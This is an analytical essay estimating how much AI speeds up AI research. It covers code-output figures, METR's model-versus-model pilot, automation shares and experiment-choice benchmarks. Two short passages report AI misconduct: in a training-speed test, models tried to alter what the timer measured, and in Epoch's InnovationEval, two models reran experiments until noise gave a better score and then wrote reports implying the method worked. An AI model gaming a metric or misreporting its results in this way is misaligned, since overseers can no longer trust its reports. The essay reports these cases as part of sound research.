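In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), these become U = s^a and M = s, so U = M^a. If coding was half the job and code output rose eightfold, U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. Research progress would rise by less, because it also depends on experiment compute.

For other values of σ, the second equation gives the coding uplift needed to produce 8 times as much code, and the first then gives the researcher uplift. At σ = 0.5, for example, the equation for M simplifies to 2s / (1 + √s) = 8, so s = 23.3. The researcher codes for about 1 hour and 20 minutes a day instead of four hours and spends the time saved on other work. Researcher uplift is then 2.75.

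| Elasticity of substitution | Coding uplift | Share of time on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The required coding uplift falls from 23.3 to 4.8 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2, but researcher uplift stays within 3% of 2.83.

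### Why the elasticity hardly matters here

Raising σ has two effects that nearly cancel out. If code can more easily replace other work, a given coding speedup is worth more. But researchers also shift more of their time to coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise. Kwa shows that for σ close to 1,

change in ln U ≈ a(1−a) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

The squared term comes from the higher value of a speedup, and the subtracted term comes from the smaller speedup needed. The two terms are equal when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to this.

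If we knew only that coding had become 8 times as fast, our estimate of researcher uplift would depend much more on σ. It would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers to measure code output rather than coding speed. Output also depends on how much time people choose to spend on coding, which indicates how useful they find more code.

The result depends much more on the share of the job that was coding before AI. Kwa used one half because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable, and kept it fixed for simplicity. Under Cobb-Douglas, a share of one third gives an uplift of 2, and a share of one quarter gives 1.68. Most engineers in Google's 2024 trial coded for no more than half the day, so one half could well be too high for people whose main job is research. This weakness is at least as serious as any of the problems with the code itself.

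The eightfold rise also limits how low σ can be. At σ = 0, even instant coding could only double the output of code and other work, so an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. Kwa rejects values below 0.5 because the rise would then require coding to be more than 23 times faster and take up less than 17% of people's time.

Someone who already believes σ is low could draw the opposite conclusion. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it, such as reviewing. If the same value applied within a researcher's job, coding in the model would have to be about 270 times faster and take 1.5% of the day. Those figures are hard to believe, but that could be because researchers are producing more code than is useful, which would violate the model's assumption that they divide their time well. Anthropic says human code review has become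 a bottleneck, which fits with a fairly low σ.

### Wordier code

To estimate how much of the rise could be padding, Kwa used data from METR's 2025 trial on the ten developers who had completed pull requests both with and without AI. They added roughly 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57).

Here is what happens to the Cobb-Douglas result if all of the extra lines are padding:

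| Lines with AI, relative to without | Increase in code after correction | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 6.6 | 2.56 |
| 1.83 | 4.4 | 2.09 |
| 2.57 | 3.1 | 1.76 |

Wordiness alone could therefore bring the uplift below 2, but only if the true value is near the upper end of the interval. The correction is too large if some of the extra lines are useful tests or documentation. It could also be too small, because the trial used models from early 2025 and developers on strict open-source projects probably trimmed AI code more carefully than a researcher would.

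Kwa's best argument against a large correction for wordy AI code is the timing of the growth. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the growth from 2.5 to 8 times must have another cause. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code, and AI's share of merged lines rose from 50% to 80% over those two quarters of growth, wordiness would account for a factor of only about 1.2 of the 3.2-fold increase. Even if the entire rise to 2.5 came from wordiness, a real 3.2-fold increase would still give a researcher uplift of 1.8.

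This argument is weaker if people have stopped reading the code. When an agent writes more than anyone has time to check, nobody notices duplicate functions or unnecessary tests, and the code can become more bloated even if the model's style hasn't changed. Anthropic could settle much of this by taking samples of human and AI code, cutting each to the fewest lines that still work, and comparing the fraction of lines left in each.

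### Routine code and critical code

AI probably speeds up writing routine code more than writing code where a mistake could ruin an expensive experiment. If most of the extra lines are routine, the value of the code has risen less than eightfold.

Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. The speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if low-stakes code becomes 8 times faster to write, high-stakes code becomes only twice as fast. The split between coding and other work stays at half and half.

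Kwa's estimates contain a small inconsistency. The model assumes that, before AI, researchers divided their time between the two kinds of code in the best way, but its formula for the value of code implies that they did so only where the two kinds took equal time. The last column of the table uses weights adjusted so that the pre-AI division was the best one.

| Low-stakes share of coding before AI | Low-stakes speedup | High-stakes speedup | Researcher uplift, Kwa | Researcher uplift, adjusted |
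|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

The uplift stays above 2 either way, so this problem does not overturn the argument by itself. Combining it with the central estimate for wordiness gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 in Kwa's version and 1.92 to 2.07 with the adjustment.

The uplift could be even lower if AI sped up a small amount of routine coding more than 20 times and barely helped with anything else. Kwa finds this implausible because Anthropic's staff now write very little code by hand, and they would presumably write more of the critical code themselves if AI didn't save time on it.

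### Code that adds little

Some of the new code may work well but do almost nothing for research. Kwa gives examples of such Cadillac tasks from METR, where people have built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check.

Other new code is valuable to the company without advancing its research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic reports that the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes greatly benefit customers but may do little for the next model. If the growth in code comes mainly from product teams, the uplift for researchers could be much smaller than the average suggests.

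An earlier survey by Anthropic found that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. If this extra work produced 27% of the merged lines and was worth nothing, the eightfold rise would shrink to 5.8-fold and researcher uplift to 2.4. The extra work could account for more than 27% of the lines, because people are most likely to take it on where AI produces code quickly, but some of it must be useful.

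In the Cobb-Douglas model, extra code is also already worth less. When code output rises 8 times and researcher output rises 2.83 times, one more line of code is worth 2.83 / 8, or about 35%, of what it was worth before AI. A further discount makes sense only if the new code is even less useful than that, for example because people misjudge its value.

Kwa also suggests a minimum value for such code, based on how fast AI produces it. If AI makes dashboards 25 times faster to build, an hour's work on them produces what used to take 25 hours. A researcher who divides time sensibly would spend that hour only if the result was worth at least an hour of ordinary work, so code that once took an hour must be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of ordinary work. If half of the merged lines were worth this little and the rest were worth as much as before, the eightfold rise would count as a 4.2-fold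 rise, giving an uplift of 2.04.

The minimum doesn't apply to researchers who spend time on code because it is fun or easy. Suppose coding has become 5 times faster, and a researcher who used to code for half the day now codes for 80% of it. Code output is 5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 8 times its old level, but other work has fallen to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times its old level. Under Cobb-Douglas, researcher uplift is √(8 × 0.4) = 1.79. If the researcher had kept the old split, code output would be only 5 times its old level, but uplift would be 2.24.

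Kwa acknowledges that people may misuse time in this way, but thinks the effect on total code is secondary. The developers in METR's 2025 trial kept choosing to use AI even though it slowed them down, which is a reason to worry more. Kwa attributes part of that mistake to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

### Who counts as a contributor

Anthropic's chart counts a person as a contributor if they wrote any merged code in the previous twelve months. If salespeople start making small changes with Claude's help, they lower the average, so the eightfold figure understates the growth among researchers. If people who rarely wrote code stop altogether, the average rises even though nobody is writing more. Kwa thinks a large shift of people out of coding is unlikely.

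Kwa reads the figure as an average, total code divided by the number of contributors, so it need not describe the median contributor. Suppose one contributor in ten writes 71 times as much code as before, perhaps by running many agents at once, while the others' output is unchanged. The average increase is then (71 + 9) / 10 = 8. But under Cobb-Douglas, the heavy user's uplift is √71 ≈ 8.4 and everyone else's is 1, so the average uplift is only 1.74.

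A less extreme case weakens the argument much less. If half of the contributors write 15 times as much code and the other half write as much as before, the average uplift is 2.4. Anthropic could easily show how the increase is distributed by publishing the median and spread along with the average.

### Nate Rush's objection

Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought that Kwa was drawing too strong a conclusion from a single number. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might have very little value. The true increase would then be

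8 / (1.5 × 2) = 2.67

and, under Cobb-Douglas, researcher uplift would be √2.67 = 1.63. The elasticity matters a little more at this lower level of output, but the uplift is below 2 throughout the plausible range, at 1.78 for σ = 0.5 and 1.5 for σ = 2.

With coding at half the job, the Cobb-Douglas result stays above 2 as long as real code output has risen at least fourfold. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the combined discount on the eightfold figure is more or less than 2. Each of Rush's discounts is modest, but together they come to well over 2. The discount of 1.5 for wordiness is also below Kwa's central estimate of 1.83.

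The discount for low-value code is harder to defend, because the model already reduces the value of each additional line. Rush's factor of 2 would have to be in addition to that reduction, perhaps from product work or poorly spent time. Rush attributes some of it to irrational behavior, which the model leaves out, but nobody has measured how much there is.

Kwa's calculation also leaves out any speedup from AI in the rest of the job. If other work became 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, and Rush's from 1.63 to 1.86. For Rush's figure to reach 2, other work would have to be 1.5 times as fast.

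Kwa's central estimate of an uplift of about 2.5 is possible, but the discounts and the share of time spent coding are uncertain enough that anything from about 1.5 to 3 would be consistent with the published data. An eightfold rise in code is still hard to reconcile with little or no uplift. Under Cobb-Douglas, an uplift of 1.2 would mean that real code output had risen by a factor of only 1.44, so more than four fifths of the merged lines would have to be worthless.

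### The 45-fold figure

Anthropic published a much larger figure in October 2026, in a filing for its public share offering. Average daily code contributed per engineer in the three months to September 30 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

Repeating Kwa's calculation with M = 45, and coding again at half the job, gives a much wider range:

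| Elasticity of substitution | Coding uplift | Share of time on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 27 | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

The two effects of σ no longer cancel out, because M = 45 is far from 7.39. According to the approximation for σ near 1, researcher uplift is about 40 times as sensitive to σ as it was at M = 8.

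At σ = 0.5, the uplift of 3.7 is already close to 4, the most that instant coding could provide. Coding takes so little of the day that making it even faster would hardly help. At σ = 1 or above, there is no such limit, and faster coding keeps raising the researcher's output.

These rows also contain some extreme coding speeds. An engineer who used to code for half the day could at most double that time, so producing 45 times as much code requires coding at least 22.5 times as fast. Kwa thought in July that the speedup was probably below 23. That would still hold only if Anthropic's engineers spent nearly all of their time coding, but the company says that they increasingly direct and review Claude's work. Either coding became much faster over the summer, or much of the additional code is not equivalent to what people used to write.

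It is also unclear how comparable the two figures are. The baseline is now 2024 alone, which should make little difference because output was flat from 2021. The change from contributors to engineers could matter more, since it may exclude people who write only a little code. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the generated code reaches users without human changes. If the new count includes scripts and experimental code that the old one left out, it could be much higher without any change in how people work.

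The size of the jump also suggests a difference in what Anthropic counted. Code per contributor grew 2.3-fold from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and 1.4-fold from the first to the second. The figure then rose 5.6-fold in the third quarter, to 45. Better models could explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

Applying Rush's discounts to the new figure leaves a real increase of 15 times, and a researcher uplift of 3.2 at σ = 0.5, 3.9 at σ = 1 and 4.3 at σ = 1.5. Reducing the uplift to 2 under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) would take a combined discount of more than 11. However, the spring discounts may be too small for the autumn, because people can check a smaller share of the code when there is much more of it.

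A record of how Anthropic's engineers spend their time could narrow the range considerably. If they divide their time well and still spend about half of it coding, the Cobb-Douglas row is the right starting point. If coding has fallen to a fifth of their time, σ is around 0.7 and the uplift is about 4.9 before any discount for padding or low-value code.

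## A controlled test on a machine-learning research task

Anthropic's code counts come from professional AI developers but have no control group. In November 2026, METR published a small randomized experiment on a machine-learning task. Participants using a newer Claude model reached the same result 1.8 times as fast as those using an older one.

### Newer AI against older AI

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, reaching it about 1.8 times as fast.

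This work is useful to an AI company because a script that runs twice as fast lets a team run twice as many experiments on the same chips. METR released the result as a rough note, which got less review than its papers do, and the pilot was mainly meant to test the method.

The method avoids the worst problems of METR's late-2025 trial. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, but far fewer would mind spending a day with a slightly older model. Because METR chooses the task, participants can't hold back the tasks where AI would help most or inflate the result by building unneeded dashboards.

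The comparison is also closer to what a model of AI research requires, which is the gain from better AI for people who already use AI. The pilot measures this gain for one task.

The drawback is that the pilot doesn't measure how much AI helps in total. Its results are consistent with people doing this task 1.2 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as by hand and about 2.2 times as fast with Fable 5, but also with factors of 3 and 5.4, respectively.

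### Turning a score into hours

METR measured how many hours one group took to match the other's final result, rather than comparing how fast the two groups' scripts ran after eight hours. A model of research takes labor as an input, and nobody knows how much labor another minute off a script's runtime is worth.

The speedup factor can be very sensitive to small differences in the score. Suppose the script takes 60 minutes at the start, and the group with the older model cuts that to 32 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 30 minutes after eight. A group with a newer model that reaches 30 minutes after 4.4 hours is only two minutes ahead, but its speedup factor is 8 / 4.4, or about 1.8. If those two minutes were luck, the true factor is 1. One unusually good engineer could easily make that much difference in a small group.

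The factor also depends on how long the study lasts. If the older group makes no progress after eight hours, and METR lets everyone continue to sixteen, the newer group will still have matched the older group's final result after 4.4 hours. The factor is now 16 / 4.4 = 3.6, although neither model has changed. In research, a better model may find an idea that people with the older one would never have tried. No number of extra hours with the older model would then produce the same result, so a speedup factor is the wrong way to describe the gain.

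A score based on runtime also needs checking. In a separate test, several models worked alone to make a small image classifier train faster, and all of them tried to change what the timer measured. A person working alongside the model might catch this, or might not check for it.

### Waiting time and compute

The pilot measures active human time, not time spent waiting for computations to finish. Suppose a project needs 20 hours of waiting whichever model people use. Cutting active time from 8 hours to 4.4 then reduces the total from 28 hours to 24.4, so the project finishes only 1.15 times as fast.

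Active time is still the right measure for a model of AI research with separate inputs for labor and experiment compute, because a researcher can do other work while an experiment runs. But the comparison is fair only if both groups use the same amount of compute. People with a better AI model might try more versions of the script per hour, and some of their gain would then come from extra compute.

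In a Cobb-Douglas production function with equal weights, doubling compute raises output as much as doubling labor. If the Fable 5 group used 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same result, its labor was only 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2 times as productive. If it used half as much, the factor would be 3.6. A larger study should therefore record the compute each participant uses, and ideally limit it.

Active time also becomes harder to interpret as AI needs less supervision. Someone who spends five minutes writing a prompt and comes back to a finished script has used 1/96 of an eight-hour day, but a 96-fold speedup would mostly reflect work the AI did alone. Running each model on the script without a person would show how much the person adds.

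### Multiplying the gains from successive models

METR was already running tests with Opus 4.6 in early March 2026, and developers had Fable 5 by mid-June, so the two models are only months apart. Not every new model may bring a similar gain, but if they did, three successive gains of 1.8 times would make people 5.8 times as fast.

Multiplying the speedups between successive models is correct for a single task with a fixed target. If reaching the target takes 8 hours with one model, 4.4 with the next and 2.2 with the one after, the speedups are 1.8 and 2, and their product is 3.6, the same as the speedup from the first model to the last. But the next study would probably use Fable 5's eight-hour result as its target, which is harder to reach, and the speedup there may be different. Eventually the script will run about as fast as the hardware allows, and no model will be able to improve it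 further.

Multiplying also gives the wrong result if the factor is for a whole job. If work like this takes up a quarter of a researcher's time, AI speeds up nothing else, and the mix of tasks stays the same, a speedup of 1.8 on that work raises the researcher's output by a factor of 1.13. Three successive speedups of 1.8 on that work raise output by a factor of 1.26, not the 1.42 that multiplying gives, because each one leaves less time to save.

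Using new tasks in each study would fix this, if the tasks are a fair sample of what people do at the time. It would also narrow the gap between METR's lower and upper bounds on value uplift. In the example of the engineer with dashboards, value rose by a factor of 1.54. Here are the bounds if the same change happens in several equal steps, with one study for each step, and we multiply the results:

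| Number of studies | Lower bound (old tasks) | Upper bound (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 1.63 |

Statistical agencies link yearly price indexes for much the same reason. People's shopping changes little from one year to the next, so the choice of basket matters less.

But errors also multiply. If each of five studies overstates the gain by 10%, the combined estimate overstates it by 61%. There is good reason to expect overstatement, because researchers like tasks with a clear score, and AI companies train their models on such tasks.

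One proposal for regular studies would have engineers attempt about 50 tasks with each important new model, every few months. It roughly estimates a cost of $10,000 per model, assuming the tasks take about an hour each. Tasks as long as METR's would cost eight times as much, and the group with the older model would double the total. Engineers would also have to swap tasks between rounds, because anyone who has already optimized a script will be quicker the second time.

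Fifty tasks might be enough to detect a large gain. Lijo's figure of 1,350 tasks was for detecting a 10% change in time. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect on the log scale, so detecting a 1.8-fold change would take about 40 tasks, while a 1.2-fold change would take about 400. Giving both groups the same tasks should reduce the noise somewhat. When models are released frequently, the small gain from each release would still be hard to detect, so it might be better to skip a generation or two between tests.

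Britain's AI Security Institute has also piloted a productivity study, described in its *AI and the future of work*. The study used common workplace tasks and aimed for a representative sample of the country's workers. This design suits questions about the whole economy, but a model of AI research needs research tasks sampled with the same care.

### A better model and the same amount of merged work

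An unplanned experiment in June 2026 gave a much less impressive result for Fable 5. A US export-control order cut off access to the model on June 12, and for 19 days its users had to go back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared 297 affected developers with 8,908 others, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of Hua's paper.

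Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied five model upgrades during 2026, covering 1,208 developers. The number of pull requests they merged each week rose by 2.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These findings don't directly contradict METR's. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the gap between the models was probably smaller. The share of pull requests that get merged also doesn't measure how long they took to write. Weekly merges are closer to a measure of output, but a developer who finishes early may not spend the rest of the day on another pull request.

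Merging is a weak test of quality here too, because people merged their own pull requests in about 95% of cases, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. The data cover only the roughly 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests that name the model.

Hua suggests that the older model could already do most of the tasks developers gave to agents. I find this the most convincing explanation for the two results, because METR's task always allows for a faster script, while a routine bug fix is finished once it works.

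 Research has plenty of both kinds of work.

Starting to use an agent seems to increase merged work more than getting a better one does. Pipeline Mag compares Hua's result with a Microsoft study of an early 2026 rollout, in which developers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. If the same were true of research, a model that applied METR's factor of 1.8 to everything researchers do would greatly overstate the effect of each new release.

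### How far software work resembles research

METR's pilot uses a research task in an artificial setting, while the open-source trials use real work that mostly isn't research. Neither is a representative sample of machine-learning researchers' usual work, and the ways they differ from it bias the results in different directions.

The open-source trials are probably too pessimistic because the developers were familiar with the code, and AI helped them least with the work they knew best. An engineer who maintains a company's main training code also knows it well, but a researcher testing an idea from someone else's paper often starts with unfamiliar code.

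Research code also tends to be used for a shorter time. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Code rejected for its style or missing documentation might still be fine for an experiment that runs once, but incorrect code may make the experiment worthless. Some research code does stay in use for years, because every later model depends on it.

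Results are harder to check in research than in either kind of trial. Anyone can time a script, and a software project has tests that fail when something breaks, but an experiment with a bug often still produces a plausible number. For example, if test questions leak into the training data, the model's score goes up and the researcher may think the idea worked. AI that writes experiments faster doesn't help much if people must spend the saved time looking for mistakes like this.

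Software tests often finish in minutes, but a training experiment can take days, so a researcher gets fewer chances to correct a bad decision. Faster coding saves little calendar time when experiments take that long. Choosing better experiments could save much more, but neither METR's pilot nor the open-source trials measure that well.

Participants in the pilot chose which changes to the script to try, but METR had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, which is often the hardest part of research. AI seems to be weaker at this. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's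 own work met the standard for an employee. A person can supply the missing judgment, but their time then limits the speedup.

Gains may also differ by research field. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed less of the coding work framed as safety research than of matched work without that framing.

### How researchers spend their time

To apply the pilot's result to a whole job, a modeler has to know how much of the job resembles the pilot's task. No dedicated study seems to exist of how machine-learning researchers divide their time. Kwa's estimate that coding takes half the time was informal, and the Google trial covered software engineers.

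Records of what people ask coding agents to do are a partial substitute. Pipeline Mag cites an analysis of 4,782 real agent sessions by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. New features and bug fixes made up 45% of the work, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software problems. The rest was mostly questions, planning, review and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). It isn't clear whether the figures cover all sessions or only those with several messages. They also describe developers, and researchers' sessions might include more data analysis and less maintenance.

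Here is what a factor of 1.8 implies for different shares of a researcher's time, if the newer model doesn't speed up anything else. The shares are for someone who already uses the older model. As before, labor has a weight of one half in research progress and compute stays fixed.

| Share of time on similar work | Researcher output, same mix | Researcher output, mix shifts | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
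| 10% | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.02 to 1.03 |
| 25% | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.06 to 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.13 to 1.16 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.34 |

The share of time researchers spend on this kind of task matters far more than whether they change their mix of tasks. Optimizing a script against a clock is fairly specialized, so for most researchers 10% may be closer than 50%. But Fable 5 presumably helps with other coding too, perhaps by less, so the 10% row is probably too low an estimate of the total benefit.

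Collecting better data on time use would cost much less than running another trial. In its spring survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how they divided their time between activities and how much they used AI for each. An AI company could ask its researchers the same questions, check the answers against a few weeks of calendars and activity logs, and choose tasks for the next controlled study in proportion to the hours researchers spend on each kind.

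## When AI does the research work itself

METR's pilot, like the trials before it, measured people who had AI to help them. But at AI companies, people increasingly give AI a whole task and only review the result. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (R&D) work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

When AI does the research itself, a productivity factor for assisted people doesn't describe the work well, so a model of AI research needs a separate number for it.

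### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done and how much AI took part, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

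The ratings use a scale proposed by Epoch AI, similar to the one for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without human involvement. "Led" means AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. No work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5 by August, but more than 90% was at the collaboration level or above.

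About two thirds of the work was therefore collaboration, in which people still did part of the job. This is how Claude could write more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May but lead only a quarter of its R&D in August. An engineer who asks Claude for one function after another gets a lot of code from it but still directs the task.

Using Claude to rate Claude's work is a weakness, because a separate copy is likely to have the same blind spots. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like this one.

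The growth since February is also hard to interpret. A task counts only once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it, so if many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a small improvement in Claude could have moved them all across. Extending the trend as if Claude had become 26 times as capable would be a mistake.

The 26% is a share of Anthropic's list of tasks from July 2026, which includes any extra work people had started giving Claude by then. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does. For example, if staff do 100 hours of work a week and Claude adds dashboards that would have taken them another 35 hours, Claude leads 35 / 135 = 26% of the work without having taken over any of the old work.

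### Better workers or more workers

Augmentation means that AI helps people do their work. A model can represent it by multiplying human labor:

L = u × H

H is the number of human researchers and u is their uplift. Automation means that AI does the work itself, and a model can represent it by adding a second workforce:

L = H + q × A

A is the number of AI copies at work, and q is the amount of human research labor that each copy replaces. If q is 0.1, ten copies do the work of one person.

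Suppose that 100 researchers with access to 1,000 copies of an AI get as much done as 150 researchers without AI. The first formula fits if u is 1.5, and the second fits if q is 0.05. They agree about the present but not about what happens if the company changes anything:

| Situation | Labor if u = 1.5 | Labor if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 1,000 copies | 150 | 150 |
| 100 people, 2,000 copies | 150 | 200 |
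| 50 people, 1,000 copies | 75 | 100 |
| No people, 1,000 copies | 0 | 50 |

A trial of AI-assisted people provides evidence only about the first row. The true q could be zero, as it presumably was for early autocomplete, which produced nothing unless someone was typing. It could also be higher than 0.05 if agents do useful work overnight that doesn't appear in any participant's recorded time.

For the same reason, a modeler can't find the effect of full automation by extending a trend in u. Suppose the second formula is correct and the company keeps its 1,000 copies while cutting its staff. With ten people left, total labor is 60, so the measured uplift is 60 / 10 = 6. With one person left, it is 51, even though the AI has not improved. With nobody left, the uplift is 50 divided by zero, and the first formula gives an output of zero however large u had become.

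A third approach is to let AI take over a growing share of tasks. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill a share s of people's time, people can spread themselves over the rest. Output then rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s):

| Share of former working time that AI takes over | Research output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
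| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Anthropic's 26% figure would give a factor of 1.35 if the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. If supervising a task takes a third as long as doing it, the factor would be 1.21.

In this model, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% raises output tenfold, but until AI can do every task, extra copies can't replace the people who do the rest. In the second-workforce model, the company can always get more labor by running more copies. Which model applies depends on whether there is some part of research that AI can't do alone.

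### Choosing experiments

AI is already very good at designing experiments and learning from the results when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight tasks of this kind, including selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models.

The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This separates judgment about experiments from programming skill. Each run has 40 hours of computation on one H100, a data-center chip, and must finish within 120 hours. The 24 human experts, at least two for each task, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They were not allowed to use AI to think up experiments or interpret results.

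Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computation the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. If the human's final score took 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. If the model's final score was worse, they compared the two at that score instead.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison is with the best attempt at each task, so the typical expert was probably further behind. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

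The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two trends can differ because a small lead in score can correspond to many hours, as in METR's pilot.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

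None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published ideas. But the human submissions contained no new components either, so the test doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything.

In a production function, the multiplier applies to experiment compute, not to labor. If compute and labor each have a weight of one half, and AI used all of a company's experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as its staff do now, research effort would rise by a factor of 2.3^0.5 = 1.52. The ends of the multiplier's interval give factors of 1.07 and 2.09. These figures assume that the company's staff choose experiments about as well as the best experts in the test, and that the advantage holds for much larger experiments running in parallel.

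Better choices could matter even more if compute is a serious bottleneck. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labor can only double research effort while compute stays fixed. If better choices made that compute 2.3 times as productive, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4.6 times the original effort.

### Attempting a whole project

AI does much worse when it also has to come up with the main idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one. That technique, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, told it to beat a strong existing method, and cut off its internet access.

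Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "not yet". Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training and borrowed from methods Sol already had access to. After allowing for both problems, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but stopped after several experiments went badly. So a model can know the right idea and still fail to make it work.

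SDPO is a demanding comparison, though, because researchers try many ideas that fail and Epoch chose one that had succeeded. No human team tried to find a technique of similar value from the same starting point with 3,000 GPU-hours, and many teams might have failed.

Neither model reported its failure honestly. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, then wrote reports implying that the method had worked. Such misleading reports make AI less useful even for projects where it sometimes succeeds, because people have to spend time checking whether it did.

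Suppose a project takes a person T hours, AI completes it with probability p, and checking the AI's work takes c hours. If a person has to redo every failure, each attempt saves an average of

p × T − c

hours of human time. For a 100-hour project with a 20% chance of success and 10 hours of checking, the saving is 10 hours. If a misleading write-up makes checking take 30 hours, the company loses 10 hours on each attempt. The effective q can therefore be negative for an AI that succeeds one time in five.

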